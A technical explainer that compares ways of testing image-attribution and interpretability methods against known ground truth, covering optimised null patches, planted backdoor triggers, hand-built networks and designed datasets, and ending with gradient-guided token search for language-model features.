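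max(|a(N) − a(∅)|, |a(A, N) − a(A)|) / (a(A) − a(∅))

Running the network with N at partial strength as well would reveal the cases in which a faded N affects the output.

Discarding the failed patches can bias the sample. If most of the rejected pairs involve similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, the remaining test may be easier than the original. The tester should report how many patches failed and for which classes.

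### Testing the parts of a patch

The tester can find out which parts of a patch matter by dividing it into tiles and replacing some of them with the background noise. Replacing only one tile at a time would miss redundant tiles.

If A and N have four tiles each, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of tiles, so the tester can run all of them and calculate the exact Shapley value of every tile. The results would show whether parts of N have effects on output a that cancel out, and whether the network ignores parts of A. They also give the test a correct answer within each patch, though only at the resolution of the tiles. The 256 runs take little compute compared with the hundreds or thousands of optimisation steps needed to make a patch. With 16 tiles per patch, there would be more than four billion combinations, so the tester would have to sample them.

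Alternatively, the tester can shrink A until the output starts to fall. This removes inactive borders, but if A contains redundant evidence, it may also remove parts that contributed to the original output. The tester should then use the smaller patch, because its correct answer may differ from the larger patch's.

Replacing a tile creates new edges, and the network may respond to those too. Repeating the measurement with several different noise fields averages out part of this effect.

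### Removing the effect of conspicuousness

Matching the brightness and contrast of A and N helps, but a method may respond to some visual property that the tester hasn't matched. A more general solution is to use the same two patches in both directions. N must be null for output a, and A must also be null for output b. The tester explains both outputs and combines the results:

score = √((credit for N / credit for A, explaining a) × (credit for A / credit for N, explaining b))

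Suppose a method ignores the network and always gives A twice as much credit as N because A is brighter. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the score is √(0.5 × 2) = 1. The score stays at 1 no matter how different the patches look. A method that follows the network's outputs gets a low ratio in both directions, so its score is low.

The extra condition adds two terms to the loss, so more patches may fail. An edge detector is a useful check on the program because it gives the same heatmap for both outputs and must score exactly 1.

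### Changing the position, background and reference

The tester should swap the positions of A and N during evaluation, because a method that favours the top of the image would otherwise have an advantage whenever A is at the top. Placing the patches on new noise backgrounds shows whether they depended on the original one. The null condition must hold for each new layout, since moving a patch can change its effect.

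Attribution methods that need a reference input should use the same noise as the test. If developers normally use a black image, the tester can make N null relative to both the noise and the black image by adding loss terms that compare N with a black square. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) suggests optimising the reference input itself so that it removes information but stays close to the data. Such a reference depends on the network, so every method in the comparison would need to use the same one.

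Kiourti and colleagues offer a way to vary a finished image slightly. They train a generator to produce images that stay close to the original and have a similar class score. If a method gives N little credit on the original but a lot on its variations, the first result was partly due to chance. A new generator must be trained for each image, which would take a lot of computation for a benchmark of 1,000 inputs.

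### Comparing the patch with photographs

An optimised stimulus can raise a model's output far above what a photograph produces. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which examines a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image raised the predicted response of a region that specialises in faces about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The comparison used only one portrait, but a difference of that size suggests the optimisation had gone well beyond ordinary faces.

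A simple precaution is to optimise the stimulus towards a constant output that photographs of the class also reach. Activations in earlier layers could still be unusual, so the tester should also compare those with the activations for photographs. For a patch on noise, a piece of a photograph pasted onto the same noise at the same size is a fairer comparison than a complete photograph, because the noise alone makes the activations different.

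Natural patches can also replace the optimised ones. Stephen Casper and colleagues did something similar in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022). They used a generator to make adversarial patches, looked for recognisable features that seemed to push the network towards a wrong class, and pasted ordinary pictures of those features into photographs. If the network then makes the predicted mistake, the mistake doesn't depend on a pattern that only optimisation can produce.

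For a null test, the tester could cut patches from many photographs of espresso and baboons, measure their effects and keep the pairs that meet the null condition. These patches aren't optimised, so a method that ranks well on both these and optimised patches probably didn't succeed because of quirks of the optimisation.

Natural patches usually have weaker effects, as Brown and colleagues' picture of a real toaster did. Many candidates will also fail the null condition, and those that pass may be unusually plain or clear examples. A natural patch also still has an unnatural border when it is pasted in. If the results on natural and optimised patches differ, any of these factors could be the cause, as could a quirk.

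### A protocol for one null-patch test

The following protocol combines these checks. It uses "espresso" as output a and "baboon" as output b.

1. Choose target values for both outputs from the scores that photographs of each class typically reach.
2. Optimise A and N together with the same prior. A must reach the target for a without affecting b, and N must reach the target for b without affecting a. Check both conditions with and without the other patch, and vary the noise and the positions throughout.
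3. Freeze the patches. Place them on 20 new fields of noise, with their positions swapped in half of them.
4. In each layout, measure both outputs with no patch, A alone, N alone and both patches. Discard the pair if it fails the acceptance checks.
5. Compute each method's heatmaps for a and b, using the same noise as the reference input where the method needs one.
6. Add up the credit in each patch, once with signs and once with absolute values, and calculate the score for both directions.
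7. Repeat the test with natural patches.

Suppose one layout gives these outputs:

| Patches present | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| A | 11 | 2.3 |
| N | 1.2 | 10 |
| A and N | 11.3 | 10.2 |

A alone raises a by 10, and N alone raises b by 8. The next table gives the unwanted effects as percentages of these contributions. All the thresholds are illustrative, and the tester should adjust them to the purpose of the test and fix them before looking at any heatmap.

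| Check | Illustrative threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of N on a | At most 5% | 2% alone, 3% with A |
| Effect of A on b | At most 5% | 3.75% alone, 2.5% with N |
| Effect on a of each half of N | At most 5% | +4% and −2% |
| Effect on a of N at 25%, 50% and 75% strength | At most 10% | 4% at most |
| Target outputs | Within the middle 90% of photographs of the class | Both within the range |
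| Similarity of activations to photographs | Above the lowest 5% of natural patches on the same noise | Above the lowest 12% |

The pair passes, so the tester can calculate the correct answer. For output a, the Shapley value of N is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, and that of A is (10 + 10.1) / 2 = 10.05, which gives a ratio of 0.025. For output b, the values are 0.25 for A and 7.95 for N, which gives a ratio of 0.031. A correct explanation would therefore score √(0.025 × 0.031), or about 0.03.

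Suppose an attribution method gives A a credit of 60 and N 9 when it explains a, and gives N 50 and A 10 when it explains b. The ratios are 0.15 and 0.20, so the score is 0.17. The method clearly distinguishes between the patches, but it gives the null patch about six times as much credit as it should.

A single pair is weak evidence about the method in general, so the tester would repeat the procedure with many pairs of classes. The results should include the average and spread of the scores and the share of discarded pairs. If the method averaged 0.17 on optimised patches but 0.60 on natural ones that passed the same checks, its good result on the optimised ones would be a poor reason to trust it on photographs.

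## How do optimised stimuli compare with other kinds of ground truth?

Researchers optimise generated patches for a network that is already trained. They can also get ground truth by training a chosen pattern into the network, setting its weights by hand, or designing its training data. These methods avoid some of the problems with generated patches but introduce others.

### Planting a trigger

Researchers plant a trigger by adding a pattern to some training images, relabelling those images with a chosen class and training the network on them. The network classifies ordinary photographs as before, but it might label any image containing a heart emoji "goose". A heatmap for "goose" should then highlight the emoji.

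Attackers use this technique to hide backdoors in networks. In 2020, Yi-Shan Lin and colleagues used it to build a benchmark that checks whether explanation methods find visible triggers. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted triggers and tested methods including tools that generate images to reveal what a network has learned. Those generated images were explanations to be checked against the planted triggers, whereas in the patch tests the generated image provides the ground truth.

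In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) followed Casper's design to test ten attribution methods on a ResNet-50. They chose 400 ImageNet photographs for each of four emoji and trained the network for six more rounds, adding the emoji to these photographs at random positions. They then measured each method's AUC, the probability that it scores a random emoji pixel higher than a random pixel elsewhere (50% by chance).

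The team's main aim was to improve the heatmaps. SPADE removes connections that the network doesn't need for a particular image:

1. Make altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Run them through the network and record the inputs X and outputs Y of each layer.
3. For each layer, set a fixed share of the weights W to zero and choose the rest to minimise ‖WX − Y‖².
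4. Apply the attribution method to the reduced network.

The next table shows the results and the insertion and deletion scores for photographs without a trigger. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for all other measures. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM heatmap by one from Guided Backpropagation.

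| Method | Trigger AUC (%) | Trigger AUC with SPADE (%) | Insertion without SPADE (%) | Deletion without SPADE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided GradCAM | 98.03 | 98.37 | 53.90 | 10.16 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 95.73 | 97.08 | 43.95 | 9.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 94.10 | 96.55 | 42.65 | 7.78 |
| LRP | 90.81 | 99.21 | 46.34 | 9.71 |
| LIME | 90.69 | 95.47 | 73.19 | 14.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 89.61 | 96.10 | 41.10 | 8.79 |
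| Gradient SHAP | 89.51 | 96.03 | 40.62 | 8.81 |
| Occlusion | 88.29 | 95.40 | 32.76 | 11.58 |
| Gradient | 87.87 | 96.21 | 29.90 | 14.95 |
| Gradient × input | 85.44 | 95.10 | 37.36 | 10.23 |

These percentages make the heatmaps look more precise than they are. If the emoji covers 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels, an AUC of 87.87% means that the average emoji pixel ranks below about 6,000 pixels outside the emoji. SPADE reduces that number to about 1,900.

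The improvement comes partly from tuning, because the team chose the share of weights to remove for each method separately, to maximise that method's trigger score. On photographs without a trigger, a faster version of SPADE improved the insertion scores of eight methods but lowered LIME's from 73.19% to 65.42%.

Also, a method may be right to give some credit to pixels outside the emoji. In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a fox with a heart emoji as "goose", and the plain gradient highlights large parts of the fox. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues are confident that the emoji alone caused the error. But suppose the emoji adds 10 to the "goose" score and the fox subtracts 3. Changing the fox would change the score, so a method that reports the size of each effect should give the fox some credit, even though it is not a reason for the prediction.

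### A recovery test for triggers

Yang and colleagues, who reject null patches as a source of ground truth, set out four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Functional mapping invariance:** the test doesn't change the network.
- **Input distribution invariance:** the test doesn't use inputs unlike the training data.
- **Attribution verifiability:** there is a correct answer to compare with the heatmap.
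- **Metric sensitivity:** the score changes when the heatmap does.

The paper that introduced BackX rates it 3.5 out of 4, compared with 3 for the benchmark by Lin and colleagues and 2.5 for null patches. This ranking depends on reading the first criterion narrowly, so that it rules out only changes made to the network during the test. BackX uses the same network throughout the test, but that network is a copy retrained to contain a backdoor, whereas null patches need no retraining. If the criterion also ruled out changes made before the test, BackX would lose a point and tie with null patches.

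The test tries to undo the trigger's effect:

1. Blend a trigger, such as a watermark, into a photograph so that the network predicts the target class.
2. Compute a heatmap for that class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the original photograph.
4. Check whether the network still predicts the target class, and count how many of the trigger's pixels the heatmap found.

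BackX also measures how far the class scores return to their original values. If t is the score for the target class and y the score for the correct class, the two measures are

remaining effect = (t_recovered − t_original) / (t_triggered − t_original)

restored evidence = (y_recovered − y_triggered) / (y_original − y_triggered)

Suppose the trigger raises the target score t from 2 to 12 and lowers the correct class's score y from 10 to 5, and the recovered image has t = 4 and y = 9. The remaining effect is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2, and the restored evidence is (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. Yang and colleagues use both measures because a heatmap that works like an adversarial attack could lower the target score without restoring the correct class's score.

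BackX takes every replacement pixel from the original photograph, so it avoids the blank areas that deletion creates. But the partly recovered images still contain fragments of a watermark, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't completely remove the influence of unfamiliar inputs.

They tested nine methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. The gradient methods and the methods related to Integrated Gradients generally beat GradCAM and FullGrad. SmoothGrad and AGI were among the best at finding important pixels. But AGI, which is related to Integrated Gradients and uses adversarial examples as reference inputs, gave unstable results because it chooses the classes for those examples at random. The gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while those related to Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs and were more consistent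 overall. Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier for the methods to find.

The ranking also depends on how the tester uses each method. Taking absolute values helped the gradient methods on every dataset. GradCAM and FullGrad tended to do better when explaining the class probability, while methods related to Integrated Gradients did better with the class score. Yang and colleagues used BackX both to choose these settings and to rank the methods, so the ranking compares the methods under settings that suit this test.

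The triggers worked on up to 100% of images, which is strong evidence that the trigger is sufficient for the prediction, whatever else is in the photograph. A patch optimised on one field of noise provides no such evidence. But a high success rate doesn't prove that the network uses the whole trigger. If the network learned to recognise only the left half of the watermark, a perfect heatmap would highlight only that half, and BackX would give it a lower score for missing the rest.

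Yang and colleagues object that the benchmark by Lin and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change in prediction. In their own benchmark, the watermark appears over many different image features during training, which makes its effect less likely to depend on a particular background. This doesn't show which parts of the watermark matter, but a tester could find out by showing the network pieces of it, just as they would test the tiles of a generated patch.

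Retraining also means that methods are tested on a network that has learned a deliberately strong shortcut. A method that finds this shortcut may do worse on features learned in ordinary training.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues set all their network's weights directly instead of training it. In the main AttributionLab experiment, each image contains patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to determine which patch colour covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, chosen so that it identifies each colour and counts its pixels.

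Colours consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the network needs a way to recognise a particular number. It starts with a check for whether x is greater than i:

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, G_i is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 5, the network computes ReLU(G₄(x) − G₅(x)). This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for x = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x = 6. A colour matches if its red, green and blue values all pass such a check, and later layers add up the matching pixels.

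Every pixel of the target colour therefore supports the answer equally. Pixels of the other patch colours count against it, because raising one class's score lowers the softmax probability of the others. Background pixels have no effect. This gives a correct value for every pixel, which neither a generated patch nor a trigger provides.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of a heatmap's credit that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, the share of the correct credit that the heatmap gives those pixels. Suppose 100 pixels are relevant, and a heatmap gives full credit (a score of 1) to 80 of them and to 40 background pixels, and none to the rest. Its precision is 80/120 = 0.67 and its recall is 80/100 = 0.8, so its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.73. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5.

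| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | All relevant pixels, ignoring signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Supporting or opposing pixels separately | Fail |
| LIME | Regions from SAM, a network trained to outline objects | Pass |
| LIME | Regions from Quickshift, an older algorithm | Pass, but below 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from Felzenszwalb, another older algorithm | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | True background as the reference input | Pass |
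| Integrated Gradients | Black reference input | Fail |
| GradCAM, IBA, Extremal Perturbation | Supporting pixels only, smoothed ground truth | Pass |

The heatmaps from the last three methods are too coarse to follow the edges of the patches, so the team smoothed the ground truth for these methods. Of the three, IBA was the most accurate, while GradCAM lost precision through blurring. Extremal Perturbation found the supporting pixels but also included many others.

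LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, so its results depend on how well the regions match the coloured patches. SAM can outline plain patches easily, but it may not divide a photograph into the parts a network uses.

The background has a value of 20 in each colour channel, so a black reference input differs from it by less than 8% of the full range. This difference was enough to make Integrated Gradients fail. The method passed with the true background as the reference, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because background pixels then score zero on any network. The same happens when a patch test uses its own noise as the reference. Photographs have no such background to use.

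### How unfamiliar inputs affect a ranking

AttributionLab can also test other evaluation methods, because the correct answer is known. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the network with extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and connect at random to the counting layers. These channels imitate how unpredictably a trained network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

They then ranked the attribution methods by their true F1 scores and compared this ranking with those from three common tests. One of these, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches the total credit the method gave those pixels. The table shows each test's rank correlation with the true F1 ranking.

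| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking has almost no relation to the truth. Trained networks may react less erratically, since this network's connections are random by design. But even without the reaction to unfamiliar colours, insertion's correlation with the truth was only 0.42. This weakens one argument for null patches, that their ranking partly agrees with insertion scores on photographs.

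### How much depends on the hand-built network

An earlier experiment shows how much the results can depend on the choice of network. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and store information in a memory. In one task, the network had to decide whether a string contained any of four pairs of letters, such as an *a* followed by a *b*, with or without other letters in between.

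Hao built two networks that solved this task perfectly. One counted letters and pairs in its memory, and the other moved between a fixed set of states as it read. He then removed the letter with the highest score, recomputed the heatmap and repeated this until the string contained none of the pairs. The table shows the average percentage of the string he had to remove, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
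|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated Gradients was almost perfect on the counting network and barely better than random on the other, although both networks gave the same answer for every string. If a benchmark had used only one of the networks, the best-scoring method would have depended on which one it used.

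Some failures may come from the weights Hao chose. In a third network, which predicted closing brackets, large weights pushed the internal values to their limits, so the gradient was zero and the gradient-based heatmaps were blank. A trained network that solves the same task with smaller weights may not produce blank heatmaps.

Knowing all the weights also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. The string "aacb" contains two a's followed by a b, and Hao expects all three letters to get credit. On the counting network, occlusion gave both a's zero credit because either one is enough. This is the problem of redundant features again, and we can't decide which answer is right by inspecting the network without a definition of importance.

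Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one either. It counts coloured pixels, whereas a network trained on photographs has to combine edges, textures and shapes, so passing their test is only weak evidence that an explanation method will work on photographs.

### Designing the data

A less artificial option is to train a network normally on images whose content the researchers control. CLEVR-XAI, which Leila Arras and colleagues published in 2022, uses computer-generated scenes and questions about the objects in them. The ground truth for each question is the objects relevant to it. Yang and colleagues point out that the objects cast shadows, so the evidence may extend beyond their outlines.

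A more general weakness is that the network may not use the features its designers intended, as happened with the network that ignored the objects in the centre of its training images. Zhang and colleagues add that a network trained to tell squares from circles could use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners.

FunnyBirds, by Robin Hesse and colleagues (2023), partly solves this by measuring what the network uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe the design and extend it to other data. Each artificial bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines which of 50 classes it belongs to. The importance of part j is

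g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the network's output. The program can draw the background behind a missing part, so removal leaves no blank area. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with such images.

The measured importance is correct even if the network ignores a part that defines the class. But it applies to the whole part, and the network may use only some of it, such as the tip of the beak. Removing one part at a time also misses redundant evidence, as other deletion tests do.

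Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They also made time series by following each bird's outline and recording its distance from the centre. For tabular data, they trained a network on three numbers with a fixed set of possible values, and measured the effect of lowering one number by a single step.

Their main measure, similarity, takes the smaller of the estimated and true importance at each position and adds these values up. If the true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a heatmap gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect heatmap scores 1. In the table, AUC measures how well a heatmap separates relevant positions from random ones, with 0.5 as chance. The RISE method covers an image with many random masks and compares the outputs.

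| Method | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: similarity | Tabular data: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |

For silhouettes, the two measures rank the methods in almost opposite orders. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background and raises their AUC. Both methods still give the wrong amounts of credit to the individual parts. The choice of measure can therefore determine which method ranks highest, even when the correct answer is known.

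The gradient's result on tabular data is near-perfect because the ground truth is the effect of a very small change in one number, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. Integrated Gradients used zero as its reference input, so it explained a much larger change. The test by Nieradzik and colleagues, which perturbs every pixel slightly, favours gradients for the same reason.

### The four approaches side by side

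| Approach | Is the studied network unchanged? | Are the inputs ordinary? | Is the answer known for each pixel? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised stimuli | Yes | No, usually patches on noise | No, only for a whole patch or its tiles | Hundreds or thousands of optimisation steps per image |
| Planted triggers | No, it has a backdoor | Mostly, photographs with an added pattern | No, only for the trigger as a whole | Extra training for each network |
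| Hand-built networks | No, it is artificial | No, simple images or strings | Yes, for a given definition of importance | Designing a network for each task |
| Designed data | No, it needs training on that data | No, but they match the training data | No, only for objects or parts | Creating a dataset and training a network |

None of the approaches combines an unchanged network, ordinary inputs and a known answer for each pixel. Optimised stimuli suit testing explanations of one particular network, because the other approaches all replace or alter that network. Planted triggers are better for testing whether heatmaps reveal a local cause in a photograph. Hand-built networks are useful for finding out why a method fails, since the researcher can change one part at a time.

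Once the network is ready, planted triggers also take less computation to use at scale, because the same emoji works on thousands of photographs, while each generated input in the null test needs its own optimisation.

### Where the rankings agree and where they conflict

GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation did best in the null test, and all three passed in AttributionLab. DeepSHAP did worst in the null test, which fits its result in AttributionLab, where it mixed up positive and negative contributions. But the agreement is limited, because Extremal Perturbation had the best null score but low precision in AttributionLab. Ashkan Khakzar worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent.

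The plain gradient did worse than Integrated Gradients on both null patches and emoji triggers, and it was the weakest method on Hao's counting network. These tests differ enough to make a shared bias unlikely, so the plain gradient's poor performance is one of the better-supported results. This finding does not hold on tests that define importance through very small changes.

Unlike the null test, BackX favours gradient methods over GradCAM. BackX's results are closer to those of Nieradzik and colleagues, who also found SmoothGrad best. BackX and their test both restore individual pixels, so they favour detailed maps, and GradCAM's maps are too coarse to follow a thin watermark. The BackX and null test results are compatible, because GradCAM can be good at finding the right region, which is all the null test measures, and poor at ranking the pixels within it.

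The results for Guided Backpropagation conflict more clearly. It came second of ten on emoji triggers but gave a lot of credit to null patches. An emoji has sharp edges and strong colours, so a method that highlights conspicuous patterns will find it. A null patch adds an equally conspicuous pattern that belongs to another class, which the photograph with the emoji lacks.

A tester could check this explanation by planting emoji triggers for two classes and putting both emoji in one photograph. If Guided Backpropagation highlights both emoji whichever class it explains, its high AUC came from their appearance. The tester would have to confirm that each emoji has little effect on the other class, which is also necessary with generated patches.

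DeepLIFT came third on emoji triggers, while the related method DeepSHAP came last in the null test. If we treat DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as the same method, the two tests have four methods in common, and the rank correlation is 0. Four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support replacing either test with the other.

The emoji ranking agrees better with tests on photographs without triggers. Across the ten methods, its rank correlation is 0.81 with insertion and 0.44 with deletion. This suggests the planted shortcut didn't make the results completely unusual. But insertion did badly in AttributionLab, so the agreement could also mean that both tests give high scores to the same kind of heatmap.

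Most of these results come from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers. GradCAM and related methods scored highest on most of the networks when tested against boxes drawn around objects, but a stricter comparison with pixel-level outlines showed that these scores largely didn't reflect accurate localisation. A developer who uses a transformer would therefore need to repeat the tests on that network. Generated patches make this possible without retraining, as long as the optimisation works on the new architecture.

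## Can optimised stimuli judge explanations of single units and of language models?

An attribution method explains one output on one input. Other explanation methods describe what a unit inside a network responds to in general, for example "this unit detects dogs". A generated patch can show which region raised an output on the image that contains it, but a description of a unit applies to every input, so no single stimulus is enough to tell whether the description is right.

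### Checking a description in both directions

If a unit detects X, inputs optimised to activate it should contain X, and inputs that contain X should activate it. A tester needs both checks. Suppose the description is "dogs" but the unit responds to all animals. Pictures of dogs would activate it as predicted, and only an optimised image of a cat or a bird would show that the description is too narrow. If the unit instead responds only to poodles, every optimised image would contain a dog, and the tester would find the error only by trying pictures of other breeds.

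A mismatch can have several causes. Suppose the optimised image for the "dog" unit shows stripes. The description may be wrong, perhaps because the dogs in the photographs behind it were lying on striped blankets. The unit may be polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things, here dogs and stripes. Or the search may have found a quirk, a striped pattern that activates the unit although stripes in photographs don't. Measuring the unit on ordinary photographs helps to separate these cases:

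| Dogs without stripes | Stripes without dogs | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response | Strong response | The unit detects stripes, so the description is wrong |
| Strong response | Strong response | The unit responds to both |
| Strong response | Weak response | The optimised stripes exploit a quirk |
| Weak response | Weak response | The unit needs both together, or something the tester hasn't named |

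### How well people predict a unit from images

Someone also has to recognise what an optimised image shows. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn about a unit from such images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit. The example images were either photographs or optimised images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

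The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants.

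Photographs may have an advantage here because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. But a correct choice doesn't prove that a participant knew what the unit detects. If all the example photographs show dogs on grass, someone who thinks the unit detects grass will also choose the new photograph of a dog on grass.

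Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made this shortcut less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly.

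Participants were right in 68% of trials after seeing optimised images and in 60% without any examples. With other examples, including ordinary photographs and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region, they were right in 66% to 67%. Optimised images therefore helped about as much as photographs, which had helped more in the earlier task. Supporters of optimised images had argued that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, but this gave them no clear advantage here. The result may depend on how the images are made, as Fel and colleagues' experiment with MACO images suggests.

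Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the original task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all the networks, and photographs helped more than optimised images wherever the team compared them. Optimised images helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but still much less than photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new photographs produced less extreme activations, so people who can recognise a unit's strongest inputs may not understand its usual behaviour.

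These experiments are a reason to check a description against strongly activating photographs before relying on optimised images. They don't show that the optimised images misrepresented the units, because an image can contain the pattern that drives a unit in a form that people can't recognise or match to a photograph.

### Test pictures made from the description

A text-to-image model can supply inputs for the opposite check, whether X activates the unit. *CoSy* (2024) uses one to test descriptions without following any gradient of the network under study:

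1. Give the text-to-image model the description, such as "polka dots", and generate a set of pictures.
2. Record the unit's activation for these pictures and for a control set of natural photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

One score is the AUC, the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph does. *LINE* (2026), which proposes a method for describing units, also sets out CoSy's other score:

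(mean activation for generated pictures − mean for controls) / standard deviation for controls

Suppose three control photographs have activations of 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures have activations of 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The other score is the difference between the generated and control means (3.25 and 2) divided by the controls' standard deviation (0.82), which gives 1.5. If the strongest generated picture had an activation of 40 instead of 4, the AUC would stay the same but the other score would rise to about 24. The AUC measures how reliably the description picks out active inputs, while the other score also reflects how strong the response is.

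The procedure doesn't search for inputs that the unit prefers, so it is less likely to find a quirk. But it also can't reveal what the description leaves out. A unit that responds to all animals would get a high score for "dogs" if few of the control photographs contained animals. A unit might also respond to the style of generated pictures, which the controls lack. The tester could check this by adding pictures generated from unrelated descriptions to the control set.

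### Why text needs a different search

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers describe its individual neurons, but these are often polysemantic, so many now study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the language model's activations x as a combination of features:

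f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations, σ is a function that leaves most of them at zero, and the W and b terms are trained weights and biases. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping only a few features active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then has a single meaning.

A program can optimise an image by making small changes to its pixels, but it can't change a token gradually, since no text corresponds to a point between "dog" and "cat". It could change the embeddings freely and then pick the nearest real tokens, but those tokens may produce a much lower activation. Suppose three tokens have embeddings of 0, 1 and 3 and produce activations of 0, 1 and 4. Free optimisation might reach an activation of 6 at an embedding of 1.9. The nearest token, at 1, produces an activation of only 1, which is lower than the 4 produced by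 the token at 3.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoid this by searching among real tokens. They extend Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest replacements and then tries them:

1. Start with a prompt, for example 12 random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the target activation for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
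3. At each position, keep a shortlist of the tokens with the most promising gradients, for example 512.
4. Create a set of new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
5. Run the language model on every new prompt and keep the best.
6. Repeat from step 2.

For the second step, the program writes each token as a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings selects the token's embedding, and the program can compute a gradient for every entry in the list. To estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, it subtracts the old token's gradient from the new one's.

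Suppose the current token has a gradient of 0.2, "for" has 1.5 and "example" has 2.0. Swapping in "for" is then estimated to raise the activation by 1.3, and swapping in "example" by 1.8. When the program runs the two new prompts, "for" might raise the activation by 2.1 and "example" lower it by 0.4, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and swapping a token is too large a change for the estimate to be reliable. The program therefore keeps "for".

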